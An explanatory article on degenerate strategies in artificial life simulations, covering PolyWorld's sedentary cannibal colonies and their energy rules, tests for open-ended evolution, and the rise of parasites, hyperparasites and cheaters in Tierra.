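# Degenerate evolved strategies in artificial life simulations

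## What is a degenerate strategy in an artificial life simulation?

Artificial life simulations are computer worlds in which entities copy themselves with variation and compete for limited resources. These entities, or digital organisms, can be short programs sharing a memory, patterns on a grid, or simulated animals with bodies and nervous systems. Researchers build such worlds to study evolution faster than they could in living things, and to see whether complex behaviour will arise without anyone programming it. Often the population instead evolves something much less interesting, a degenerate strategy, which succeeds under the rules of the world while bypassing the abilities or challenges that the designer meant to matter.

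PolyWorld, a simulator from 1994, provides a simple example. Its creatures live on a flat plain where food grows. Each has a strip of colour vision and a small neural network, and can move, turn, eat, fight and mate. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger described populations that used very little of this equipment. The creatures stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with whoever was beside them, and killed and ate one another. Yaeger had assumed that vision would be too useful to go unused, but these creatures could have lived the same way blind. It is hard to say what they failed at. If Yaeger had scored them on a task, a bad scoring rule might explain their behaviour, but once a PolyWorld population sustains itself, only survival and breeding count.

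### Selection with and without a score

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, but not DNA or any other particular material. Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* how a computer can supply all three. The program copies a data structure that serves as a genome, with random changes in the copy. Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others. A replicator is anything that leaves copies, whether it copies itself or something else copies it.

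Nils Aall Barricelli ran what were probably the first experiments of this kind in 1953. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) repeats some of them. Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. At every step, each number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers landed on the same cell, a collision rule might replace them with their sum or delete both. Groups of numbers that helped each other copy soon appeared, and so did parasites, which are replicators that reproduce by using the code, energy or copying machinery of another. Some groups could copy only in the presence of a host. Short programs in Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying code, later depended on hosts in the same way.

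Barricelli did not specify which numbers should win in his basic experiments. An engineer who wants a robot to walk, by contrast, writes an explicit fitness function, a score that decides which candidates reproduce. The program might measure how far each candidate walks before it falls, then breed from the best. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures made of blocks on their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that turned their height into speed by falling over. Sims had to let each body settle before the scoring began.

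In a simulation where walking creatures live in a field with scattered food and receive no score, speed helps a creature only by bringing it to food or a mate, and it uses energy. A creature that never takes a step may leave the most offspring, which would make it the fittest in the field. Endogenous fitness is success in surviving and reproducing that follows from the rules of the world, with no score assigned.

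Real systems often mix the two. PolyWorld starts with a makeshift score for eating, mating, moving and living out a full lifespan, and drops it only when births alone can sustain the population. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) set out to remove the fitness function completely, yet the program still picks survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions, all criteria that Sharma chose.

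A score can also become a weaker predictor of which individuals reproduce, even when the scoring rule stays the same. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, describe grid patterns that compete in pairs. A fixed function gives each pattern a score, and the pattern with the higher score copies itself into the loser's place. The average score in the population rises at first, then falls because the patterns have formed crowded clusters and get in each other's way, so a high score no longer guarantees successful copying.

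### Energy rules, rivals and stable strategies

In most artificial life worlds the scarce resource is some form of energy, and an energy rule sets how organisms gain, use, transfer or lose it. In the Tree of Life Simulation, described in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026), an agent gains energy only by eating other agents and loses it by moving, producing offspring and existing. If an attacker has more energy than its prey, the attack succeeds and the attacker takes all of the prey's energy. A failed attack wounds both agents.

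Rules like these create selection pressure, which is the reproductive advantage a trait has under given rules and against given rivals. A large energy store, for instance, should help an agent in this world because it lets the agent eat more of its neighbours and protects it from them. How large the store must be depends on how much energy the neighbours carry. Biologists use the term frequency-dependent selection when a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are.

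A table with invented figures illustrates the consequence. Suppose an organism either stays where it was born or roams, and its number of surviving offspring depends on whether the organism it meets stays or roams.

| | The other organism stays | The other organism roams |
|---|---|---|
| **Staying earns** | 2 | 1 |
| **Roaming earns** | 1 | 3 |

Two stayers find each other easily, and two roamers find both partners and fresh food. A roamer among stayers keeps wandering away from possible mates, and a stayer among roamers waits alone. Let *p* be the share of stayers in a well-mixed population, where any two members are equally likely to meet. A stayer then averages 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* offspring, and a roamer averages 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. The two averages are equal at *p* = 2/3. Staying spreads when *p* is above 2/3, and roaming spreads when it is below.

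Invasion is the spread of an initially rare variant through an established population. In a population of stayers, a lone roamer leaves one offspring while each stayer leaves two, so roaming cannot invade. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for a strategy that no rare alternative can invade. If E(S, T) is the payoff to strategy S against strategy T, then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T). The second condition covers a mutant that does as well against the residents as they do against each other. Such a mutant still fails to spread if the residents do better against it than it does against its own kind.

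Staying meets the first condition because 2 > 1, and roaming meets it because 3 > 1. Both strategies are therefore stable, and which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. A population of stayers remains at two offspring each, although the same rules would support three, because any single organism that switches to roaming does worse.

Different payoffs can produce a mix of the two strategies. If a stayer among roamers earns 4 because partners keep coming past, and a roamer among stayers earns 3 because partners are waiting everywhere, each strategy does better when it is rare. Neither is stable alone, and the population settles at half stayers and half roamers. Lehman and colleagues count this negative frequency dependence among the forces that keep evolution producing different kinds of organism.

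A strategy that is stable in this sense is stable only against the alternatives in the table, and an unlisted mutation can still displace it. Spatial worlds are also poorly mixed, since creatures that stay at home meet mostly their relatives. Reports of stability in simulations usually rest on weaker evidence than the definition requires. Yaeger called one PolyWorld species, the "dervishes", evolutionarily stable because its habit of rapid turning, which kept it away from deadly edges, lasted for many hundreds of generations. This shows that the habit persisted, but nobody had worked through the possible mutants. Only the turning stayed fixed. According to Yaeger's notes in *Polyworld Movies*, agents with a different level of aggression repeatedly came through a gap in a barrier and invaded the neighbouring population.

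### What the word "degenerate" judges

A strategy is degenerate when it falls short of what somebody wanted from the simulation, even if it succeeds biologically. The stay-at-home creatures in PolyWorld bred well enough to sustain their numbers, which is all that endogenous fitness measures. Tapeworms have no gut, but biologists don't consider them failed animals. A designer with other interests might have been pleased with the PolyWorld creatures. Yaeger himself suggested that the simple species could serve as null hypotheses about animals, showing how much crowding and wall-following can arise without elaborate behaviour.

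The mathematical sense of the word also fits rather well. A triangle is degenerate when its corners fall on one line and it loses a dimension. Yaeger wrote that the species that stayed in one place turned its world into "an almost zero-dimensional point", and that another species, which kept circling the edge, reduced it to roughly a one-dimensional curve.

Still, the label covers at least three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

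One kind of degenerate strategy is behaviour simpler than the world allows. PolyWorld's first successful species ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. This worked because there were enough food and partners. The creatures did not break or abuse the simulation's rules. The world was too easy to reward anything cleverer, and the obvious response is to make it harder.

In exploitation, by contrast, organisms benefit from a rule, or a flaw in a rule, in a way the designer did not intend. When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, some of them twitched small body parts so quickly that arithmetic errors accumulated in the simulator and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When the simulation has a written objective, such behaviour is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective without the intended result. Exploitation can also occur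 without an objective. In PolyWorld, organisms that stayed in one place flourished while newborns received energy that their parents did not lose, so their strategy was both simple and exploitative. Such cases require changing the rule, because making the world harder may leave the loophole open.

Finally, a population stagnates when its evolution stops producing anything new, though its organisms may be intricate. In the original setting of the grid model that Horiguchi and Sayama studied, one self-copying pattern usually fills the space, with little or no variation around it. Ashford and colleagues report similar behavior in Barricelli's worlds. When a single collision rule applied everywhere, self-copying groups emerged but evolution did not remain open-ended. Changes continued for longer when different patches had different rules.

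### Open-ended evolution

Stagnation counts as a failure only if the goal is open-ended evolution, which has no fixed target and keeps producing new kinds of organism. Life on Earth is the usual model for it, and simulations have only partly achieved it. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, find a fair degree of agreement on its hallmarks, the ongoing appearance of adaptive novelty and the ongoing growth of complexity, but less agreement on what produces them. They list evaluating systems by generally accepted measures among the key challenges. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also reports no full consensus on the definition of open-ended evolution.

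In 2019, Arend Hintze claimed that a simple computational system satisfied every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, and concluded that the field should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity properly. Taylor replied in *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (2020). If such a simple system does meet all the requirements, either the problem is much easier than it looked or the requirements are incomplete.

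Under one recent machine-learning definition, a system is open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer, meaning that future output remains uncertain but past output still helps to predict it. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep meeting this standard without ever getting better at anything. They measure the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given average reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing at least in proportion to time. A world with endogenous fitness has no reward to put into the formula, so their definition does not carry over directly to artificial life.

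Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* describes a test for such worlds, where "Tokyo Type 1" means the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The researcher first chooses which components to track, such as genes or species. The activity *a*ᵢ(*t*) of component *i* at time *t* is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, or zero if it is currently absent. If the total activity of all components levels off, the system fails the test. Since a component can also persist by luck, the researcher next runs a shadow population, in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real one but to random individuals, and subtracts the persistence that chance alone produces. To pass the third step, the adjusted total and median must both keep growing, and new components must keep proving adaptive. In two further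 steps, the researcher checks whether diversity and complexity keep rising as the world gets larger.

Only one self-contained artificial system, a world of neural-network agents called Geb, has passed the third step, according to Channon. De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the same procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation in 20 runs of two million time steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and showed no clear trend in the other 8. No run passed the third step, and new adaptive activity stayed at zero for most of every run. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye and counted only genes, and they acknowledge that counting individuals or species might have given a different result.

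That choice of what to count is a weak point of most definitions. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared world, notes that researchers must usually fix the entities and dimensions of interest in advance, while an open-ended system produces novelty in places nobody can fully foresee. Two measures can also diverge widely within the same run, as they did in Sharma's Genesis. Seven of its twelve runs counted as still evolving after the score was gone, because enough changes to the genomes lasted beyond 500 generations. But in all seven, the organisms' complexity stopped rising at between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale.

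## Why did PolyWorld's creatures stay in one place and eat their young?

Larry Yaeger wrote PolyWorld at Apple in the early 1990s, partly to find out whether complex animal behaviour would evolve without anyone programming it in. For a while, the only populations he got were colonies of creatures that hardly moved, mated constantly, and killed and ate one another. His one experiment on the question suggests that they stayed together mainly because it gave them mates. Yaeger called them the "indolent cannibals", and they have since become a popular example of evolution producing behaviour a programmer didn't intend. The usual explanation is that they bred children for food, and a faulty energy rule did make children a source of food that took little energy to produce.

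### How a creature lives, breeds and dies

A PolyWorld creature sees a single row of coloured pixels, which the program draws from the creature's position. These pixels, the creature's energy level and a random number feed into its neural network. The network has seven output neurons, one for each action: eat, mate, fight, move forward, turn, widen or narrow the field of view, and brighten or dim a patch on the creature's front. A creature approaches food only if evolution and learning have connected its pixels to its movement neurons in a way that takes it there, because the program has no rule that makes creatures walk towards food they see.

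Every act uses energy, even eating. Yaeger set the energy that a creature loses in one time step at

cost = *s*(Σ *a*ᵢ*k*ᵢ + *b* + *d*),

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of output neuron *i*, between 0 and 1, and *k*ᵢ is the price of that behaviour. The term *b* is a charge for the neurons and connections in the brain, *d* is a fixed drain, and *s* is the creature's strength. A creature that sits still avoids the price of moving, but it goes on paying *b* and *d*, so it can't live for ever without eating.

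Each creature has two energy stores, health energy and food value. Eating adds to both and activity drains them, but an attack drains only health energy. A creature whose health energy reaches zero dies and becomes food containing its remaining food value. With a single store, predators would gain little, because an attack would destroy the energy they could otherwise eat. With two, an attacker might remove 60 units of health energy and then find 80 units of food value in the carcass (the figures are invented).

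To mate, two creatures must overlap on the plane while the mating neurons of both are above a threshold. The program then mixes their genes, adds mutations and places a child in the world. A fight also requires overlap, but only one of the two has to attack, so a partner is harder to find than a victim.

Many starting populations cannot reproduce often enough to replace their dead, so Yaeger provided the makeshift score mentioned in the previous section. When the population falls below a set minimum, the program adds either a random creature, the child of two high scorers or, rarely, a copy of the best creature so far. Some runs never needed this help. Yaeger counted the runs that never stopped needing it as failures and described only the species from successful runs.

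The score probably did not cause the indolent cannibals, because creatures earned points for moving. They also earned points for mating, so the score may have helped constant maters get started, but it stopped influencing the colonies once they sustained themselves.

### Free energy for newborns

In the early versions of the program, parents gave up no energy to produce a child, but each newborn received a generous supply that other creatures could get by eating it. Yaeger recalls in *Polyworld Movies* that he saw only static colonies for so long that he began to worry. He had unintentionally made both mates and energy very easy to find, so the creatures had little reason to move.

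He then required each parent to give its child a fraction of its own energy. One of the parent's genes determined the fraction, and the child started life with the sum of the two contributions.

In the 1994 paper, Yaeger reports that after this change the behavior still flared up occasionally near the corners of the world, where creatures that steer badly tend to collect, sometimes for long periods. In the later notes to *Polyworld Movies*, he still sometimes sees clusters and moving swarms, but "never again the static, unchanging 'cannibal' populations". Both accounts can be true if the corner colonies never took over a whole world, or if they disappeared from later versions of the program. In both, the static colony is no longer the usual outcome. Yaeger was changing other parts of the program during the same period, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of the birth rule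 than an experiment that changed only that rule.

### An energy ledger

Simple accounts show why the birth rule mattered so much to cannibals. Suppose that a newborn carries energy *E*, each parent pays *c*, the colony recovers a fraction *f* of *E* by eating the carcass, and the acts of mating and killing cost *m* in total. One round of breeding, killing and eating then changes the colony's energy by

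*fE* − 2*c* − *m*.

The table uses invented figures, with *E* = 100 and *m* = 10.

| | Parents pay nothing (*c* = 0) | Parents pay in full (*c* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Carcass returns 80% (*f* = 0.8)** | 80 − 0 − 10 = +70 | 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 |
| **Carcass returns nothing (*f* = 0)** | 0 − 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 100 − 10 = −110 |

When births take no energy from the parents, the colony gains energy whenever *fE* is greater than *m*. When the parents supply all of the child's energy, 2*c* = *E*, and the colony can't get more energy from the child than they put in. The balance becomes −(1 − *f*)*E* − *m*, which is negative for any *f* up to 1.

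Taking only part of the newborn's energy from its parents might not have been enough. With these figures and *f* = 0.8, the cycle breaks even at *c* = 35, so parents who gave up 30 each would still have gained energy. If Yaeger had kept the newborn's energy fixed and let a gene decide how much the parents gave, selection would probably have reduced that amount. Under his actual rule, parents who give less have a child with less energy, and 2*c* equals *E* whatever the gene's value.

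PolyWorld still had one possible energy leak, because it let the experimenter set a minimum energy for a carcass. A creature that died with less than the minimum could leave more energy as food than it had at death, which would make *f* greater than 1. In the example, cannibalism would again produce a net energy gain once *f* passed 1.1. Yaeger does not report any species that lived this way.

A positive energy balance for the whole colony means that it could live by cannibalism, but doesn't explain why the habit would spread, because selection depends on which individuals leave surviving descendants. A child that its parents eat before it has bred passes on none of their genes, so eating it helps them only if the energy goes towards other children who survive. A neighbour that spent no energy on the birth may also eat the child.

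### The run without carcasses

Yaeger tested the food explanation by removing all the food that dead creatures normally leave behind. This sets *f* to zero and puts the colony in the bottom row of the table, where killing a child wastes energy no matter where the energy for the birth came from. Sedentary colonies of the same kind still emerged. Yaeger concluded that their main evolutionary benefit was the ready availability of mates. His shorter text from the same period, *PolyWorld*, calls the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer" for this reason.

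The mating rule makes his conclusion plausible. To mate, a creature that wanders off must find another and overlap with it while both have their mating neurons active. A creature that stays where it was born starts out next to its parents, which were ready to mate a moment earlier, and its own children also appear beside it. In a colony where everyone mates almost continuously, each creature is surrounded by partners, and a mutant that leaves loses them. The invented table of stayers and roamers in the previous section has the same structure.

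The control shows that these colonies did not need carcass food, but carcass food may still have made a difference when it was available. Yaeger does not report how many runs produced colonies with and without carcasses, or whether the colonies lasted equally long. He also doesn't state whether parents were already giving up energy for each birth when he removed the carcasses. This matters because energy that newborns got without any loss to their parents could support a colony even if no creature ate another.

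Yaeger did not test the following inference from the rules. Suppose again that a newborn arrives with 100 units of energy, without taking any from its parents. If it loses half a unit per time step, it can live for 200 steps without eating. Every birth has two parents, so a population stays the same size if the average creature takes part in two births during its life. A creature that mates every 50 steps would take part in four. The colony could double in each generation without eating, because every mating brings new energy into the world where the creatures are sitting.

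Once parents must give their offspring some of their own energy, births only redistribute energy that the colony already has, and its members use up some of that energy at every step. Some of them must therefore eat food that grew from the ground. A crowded colony will soon clear the food around it, so its members must spread out, move on or starve. This would explain why the repair ended static colonies but not clusters and drifting swarms, even if the creatures had gathered mainly for mates all along. Separating the effects would require comparing births with and without the transfer of energy from parents, each with and without carcass food, and Yaeger reports no such comparison.

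### How the story changed in the retelling

Most people who know of the indolent cannibals probably learned of them from *Specification Gaming Examples*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of AI systems that exploited flaws in their objectives. Its entry correctly states that giving birth required no energy, then describes a species that seldom moved and spent most of its time "mating in order to produce new children which could be eaten". In this version, the children also serve as mates, but only to produce more children to eat. Boing Boing copied the entry word for word in an article about the list.

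An anonymous contributor submitted the entry, which cites Yaeger's 1994 paper and links to a point half an hour into *Polyworld* (2007), a recorded Google Tech Talks lecture. The entry reverses the paper's order of importance and omits the run without carcasses and the later repair. The words "in order to" suggest a plan, but a PolyWorld creature cannot foresee that a child will become a meal. It mates when its mating neuron is active, and it eats when it overlaps with food and its eating neuron is active.

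Still, the food explanation did not start with the list. *Polyworld Movies* calls children "an excellent energy source" and treats food and mates as about equally important, without mentioning the control. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a dissertation whose committee included Yaeger, also says the cannibals exploited free energy by staying put and eating each other, which spared them the search for food and mates. Both are brief summaries written many years later. The run without carcasses is the only evidence that separates the two explanations, and it supports the explanation based on mates.

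### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

Three other species also found food and partners without looking for them. The "frenetic joggers", PolyWorld's first successful species, lived in a world with no barriers, where a creature that left on one side came back on the other. They could run straight ahead without ever hitting a wall. PolyWorld has an optional rule that makes very different parents less likely to produce a child, but Yaeger had not switched it on in this run. The initial variety soon blended into a single species, which remained dominant until the run ended.

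In worlds with solid borders, the "edge runners" circled along them. Runners that died left food along the route. A runner could meet partners by running slightly faster or slower than the others, turning around, or stopping. In one later population, creatures ran for most of their lives and stopped near the end, when each had three or four offspring with passing runners.

The edge runners also benefited from PolyWorld's limit on the number of creatures, which keeps the computation manageable. Once the world is full, mating produces no child until a creature dies. According to *Polyworld Movies*, the edge runners multiplied so fast that they filled the world to its limit, after which creatures that behaved differently could not reproduce. This could have shut out rivals that fed themselves just as well.

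Griffith and Yaeger (2011), in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, acknowledge that such a population cap can slow or stop evolution. In their version, when two agents mated in a world already at its limit of 300, the program killed the agent with the lowest makeshift score to make room for the child. Births could continue, but survival again depended on the score, even in populations that bred without help. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, dropped this method because it might introduce bias. Instead, they made every behaviour use more energy as the population approached its upper limit and less as it fell towards the minimum. The program still calculated the score, but only for information.

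The "dervishes" lived in a table-top world, where turning kept them away from the deadly edges and brought them into contact with food and each other.

Yaeger observed that all four species could have behaved as they did without any visual system. A jogger, for example, holds its movement neuron at full activation whatever is in front of it, and a dervish likewise keeps turning. Visual neurons use energy like any others, so selection might even have reduced their number in these populations. Yaeger proposed checking whether brains were shrinking among the dervishes, but had not yet done so.

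Yaeger identified all these species by watching them. He used "species" to mean a group of organisms whose shared behaviour produced a recognisable pattern. He assumed that genetic differences caused the patterns but did not measure them, because each creature had thousands of genes and he had no tool for comparing them. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), a later review, accordingly describes his results as qualitative, with species that "appeared" to evolve and coexist. The program also changed almost continuously, and Yaeger doubted that anyone, himself included, could reproduce many of the early results exactly.

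Yaeger reports that the simple species appeared in several separate simulations, and that whole species emerged both with and without various errors in the code, which gives the observations some support. He also includes the dervishes among the species that recurred, but this is less certain because *Polyworld Movies* describes their table-top world as the first and only one he had run.

### Runs in which the creatures searched

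The first visual response Yaeger noticed was that some creatures sped up when they saw something. This could bring them to food or a mate sooner. In other runs, creatures ran away from attackers or fought back, and a few slowed down when they reached food.

In a later simulation, the most recent before the 1994 paper, tens or hundreds of creatures sought out food and circled it while they ate, or followed other creatures. Some formed small swarms. According to Yaeger, a creature in a swarm always has partners nearby, as the cannibals did, but the swarm drifts and reaches new food when the old supply is gone.

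Yaeger never saw foraging or following in creatures with PolyWorld's original type of brain. In that design, the genes listed the strength of every connection between every pair of neurons, so a brain of 200 neurons needed 40,000 genes. In the newer design, the genes describe groups of neurons and how densely the groups connect, so 2,146 genes are enough for a brain of up to 185 neurons. Yaeger thought the new design offered significant advantages, but he did not compare the two in otherwise identical worlds, so it is uncertain how much the brain design contributed. More complex neural activity is not enough to produce foraging or following, since the agents mostly spun around when Yaeger and colleagues selected for it directly.

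In a later experiment, all the food appeared briefly in one quarter of the world, then in the next, and so on in rotation. *Polyworld Movies* reports that the agents ignored the food at first but, after many generations, reached each new patch fairly quickly. A colony that stayed in one place would have gone without food for most of the cycle.

Griffith and Yaeger measured foraging in a world with two bands of food at opposite ends. Ecologists predict that animals that are free to move will divide between patches in proportion to the food in each, a pattern called the ideal free distribution. The evolved agents came close to it. With bands of equal size, the agents inside the bands divided 65 to 35 when the food was split 60 to 40, 76 to 24 when it was split 80 to 20, and 90 to 10 when it was split 90 to 10. The agents may not always have chosen their band by sight, because those in a depleted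 band would also starve or breed less, and this alone would shift the proportions.

A change to the food rule ended the pattern. In the standard runs, the program placed each new food item in one of the bands at random, with fixed odds, so a crowded band could run short. When the program instead replaced each item in the band where an agent had eaten it, all the agents ended up in the richer band. Food there no longer ran short, so crowding did little harm and the agents gained nothing by using the other end of the world.

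The experiments in Williams's dissertation used much stricter rules than early PolyWorld. Carcasses left no food, an agent needed at least half of its maximum health energy to mate, and each parent passed on between 20% and 80% of the energy it had. Suppose two parents of equal capacity are at the threshold and each gives 20% of its energy. They drop to 40% of capacity, and their child starts at 20%, so it must more than double its energy by eating before it can breed. Within several thousand time steps, typical agents were foraging and seeking mates.

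Williams began each run with identical agents whose genes already inclined them to approach green, the colour of food, and to mate at all times. This gave them a head start, but they could not sustain their numbers without evolving further. Griffith and Yaeger also began with agents of this kind. When they tried random genomes instead, they got essentially the same results, though the time this took varied greatly from run to run.

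## How did parasites arise in Tierra?

Organisms in Tierra are short computer programs that reproduce by running copying code, one instruction at a time. The simulator handled reproduction in PolyWorld, but in Tierra the copying code is part of the organism, so an organism can lack it. Within a few million executed instructions, Tierra usually contained parasites, programs that lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead.

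Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, had not planned the parasites or the programs that exploited them. They appeared after he let his first program run freely on 3 January 1990. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, recalls expecting to spend years redesigning the system and testing better programs on it.

### A memory full of programs

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of the soup and has its own simulated processor, which steps through instructions in order. A scheduler gives the processors short turns. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treats processor time as energy and memory as living space.

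Tierra's "reaper" keeps the soup from filling up. Once programs occupy about 80% of it, the reaper starts killing whichever program is at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program generally moves up one place when it makes an error, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but doesn't erase its code.

Tierra is also designed to introduce errors. It flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, flips other bits at random across the soup, and occasionally makes the result of a calculation slightly wrong.

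Random changes like these ruin almost any ordinary machine code, and several researchers warned Ray that he would get nothing but junk. He tried to make his language more tolerant by borrowing two features from molecular biology. First, it has only 32 instructions, about as small a vocabulary as the genetic code. Second, a jump from one piece of code to another is followed by a short pattern called a template, and the processor moves to the nearest complementary pattern in memory. In most machine languages, the jump would name a numerical address instead. Templates are made of two instructions that do nothing, written 0 and 1, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Proteins in a cell connect in a similar way, by matching shapes.

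The nearest match may lie inside another program. Ray gave each program the sole right to write in its own block, which protects its code much as a membrane protects a cell, but any program may read and run the code of any other. Ray knew that such rules would determine which relationships were possible, and he named parasite and host as an example. The rules permitted parasites, although he had not written one.

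He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which he had written for debugging. It copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the template 1111 at its beginning and the template 1110 at its end, and works out its length from the two addresses.
2. It reserves a free block of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which begins at the template 1100 and copies the program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
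4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and goes back to step 2.

The program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 instructions, roughly 375 programs fill the soup and the reaper begins killing programs.

### One flipped bit

The template at the end of the ancestor, 1110, differs by one bit from the template at the start of its copy procedure, 1100. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* lists the whole program, numbering the instructions from 0. Instruction 42 is the third part of the copy template. If its lowest bit flips, the template's third digit changes from 0 to 1, making the template 1110.

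A program born with this error searches forward from its start for the template that marks its end. It stops at the altered template at instructions 40 to 43, before reaching the real end template at 75 to 78. Like the ancestor, it counts one more instruction after the template, so it measures its length as 45. It reserves space for 45 instructions and copies instructions 0 to 44. The offspring lacks everything after that, including the copy loop.

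The mutant parent probably can't produce even this offspring alone. Its copying code is intact, but the label 1100 is gone, so judging by the published listing, its call would have to find a neighbour's copy procedure.

The short offspring can still measure itself, reserve memory and divide. When it calls for the template 1100, it finds no match in its own code, so the search continues through the surrounding memory, up to a limit that Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions. If an ordinary program lies within that distance, the parasite's processor moves into that program's copy procedure and runs it. The procedure copies whatever lies at the location stored in the processor, so it copies the parasite, and the processor then returns to the parasite's own code. The parasite cannot reproduce without another program's copy procedure. Ray named it 45aaa, the first recorded type of length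 45.

A rough calculation from Ray's settings shows that the first parasite did not require unusual luck. The ancestor has 80 × 5 = 400 bits, so one copying error in 400 hits the bit that creates a parasite. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, each birth brings 0.08 errors on average, and the right error occurs about once in 5,000 births. A birth takes about 813 executed instructions, so the expected wait is about four million instructions, or about ten million at the lowest error rate Ray generally used. He reports that parasites typically emerge within the first few million instructions. Other mutations can presumably produce them too.

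A single flipped bit could produce a parasite only because the ancestor's two templates differed in one place. If they had differed in more places, parasites would have had to arise by another route.

### Why the shorter program wins

The ancestor's copy loop executes ten instructions for every instruction it copies, so about 800 of the 813 steps in a normal replication go into copying. Copying a 45-instruction program takes only about 450 steps. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, accordingly reports that parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts. This advantage depends on the scheduler not giving longer programs proportionally more processor time.

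The parasite uses its own processor to run the host's code, so the host keeps its code and all its processor time. Ray compares the relationship to commensalism, in which one organism benefits from another without directly harming it. Parasites do harm hosts indirectly, by competing with them for memory. They fill it faster than hosts do, and as the reaper makes room for new programs, hosts leave fewer descendants.

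Tierra's parasites can run a host's copy procedure any number of times, unlike PolyWorld's cannibals, which used up what they ate. But each parasite needs a host within its search limit, so when parasites become common and hosts rare, most of the parasites' calls fail. Each failure counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the top of the reaper's queue. This frequency-dependent selection prevents parasites from replacing their hosts completely.

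### From immunity to cheating

Some programs of length 79 resisted parasites. When Ray placed one 45aaa parasite between two copies of the resistant type 79aab, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. With the ancestor as its host, it survived indefinitely. In freely evolving runs, programs of length 79 sometimes dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

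The 1991 chapter does not explain how the immunity works. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reports that parasites could get around it by measuring themselves again before each copy. This suggests that immune hosts left wrong values in the registers where the parasite's processor keeps the program's size and location. Lehman and colleagues, including Ray, mention another way for hosts to escape parasites, in which the host's templates no longer match the parasite's.

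A parasite of length 51 then overcame the immunity of 79aab. It had descended from 45aaa in one step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced instruction 39. Ray tested 14 other programs of length 51 against the same host and none could invade, so length alone did not explain the parasite's success.

Other hosts went beyond resistance and became hyperparasites, replicators that exploit parasites. Ray's example, 80gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. Two changes let it exploit parasites. First, the ancestor's copy procedure ends by returning the processor to the code that called it, but 80gai's ends by jumping into 80gai's own reproduction loop, so a parasite's processor does not return to the parasite. Second, 80gai measures itself again after every copy. A captured processor runs this measuring code, which replaces the parasite's size and location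 with those of 80gai. The parasite gets one copy of itself, and after that its processor makes copies of 80gai.

Repeated measuring wastes little time when there are no parasites. The ancestor measures itself only for its first copy, which takes 26 more steps than later copies, or about 3% more. Unlike the parasite, 80gai can reproduce without victims.

In *Ecological Evolution*, Ray (1996) names two resources that Tierra's organisms can exploit in each other, code and processor time. This distinction explains why hyperparasites do so much more damage than parasites. A host can still use its code after a parasite has run it, but a parasite whose processor works for the hyperparasite 80gai no longer reproduces. Hyperparasites drove the parasites in their communities to extinction.

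The remaining population was fairly uniform, and most neighbours were close relatives. In such populations, programs evolved that could copy themselves only in groups. One of them, the 61-instruction program 61acg, jumps to a template at the end of a program instead of the beginning when it needs to measure itself again. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the processor lands near the end of that program and continues into the first instruction of 61acg. Without such a neighbour, the replication fails.

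Ray gives two reasons why this arrangement spread. First, biologists expect cooperation among close relatives, because a gene for helping spreads when it helps relatives who carry copies of it. Second, the arrangement made the programs 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly by cutting templates from four instructions to three. Three instructions allow only eight templates, and Ray thought sharing jumps with a neighbour helped the programs manage with so few. He reports no test that separates the two reasons. The second may be enough to explain the spread if the population is uniform enough to supply a suitable neighbour.

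Cheaters of only 27 instructions then invaded the groups. A cheater lies between two social programs and catches the processor as it crosses from one to the other. The cheater writes its own size and location into the registers and passes the processor on, past the point where the social program would have measured itself. The social program's processor then copies the cheater.

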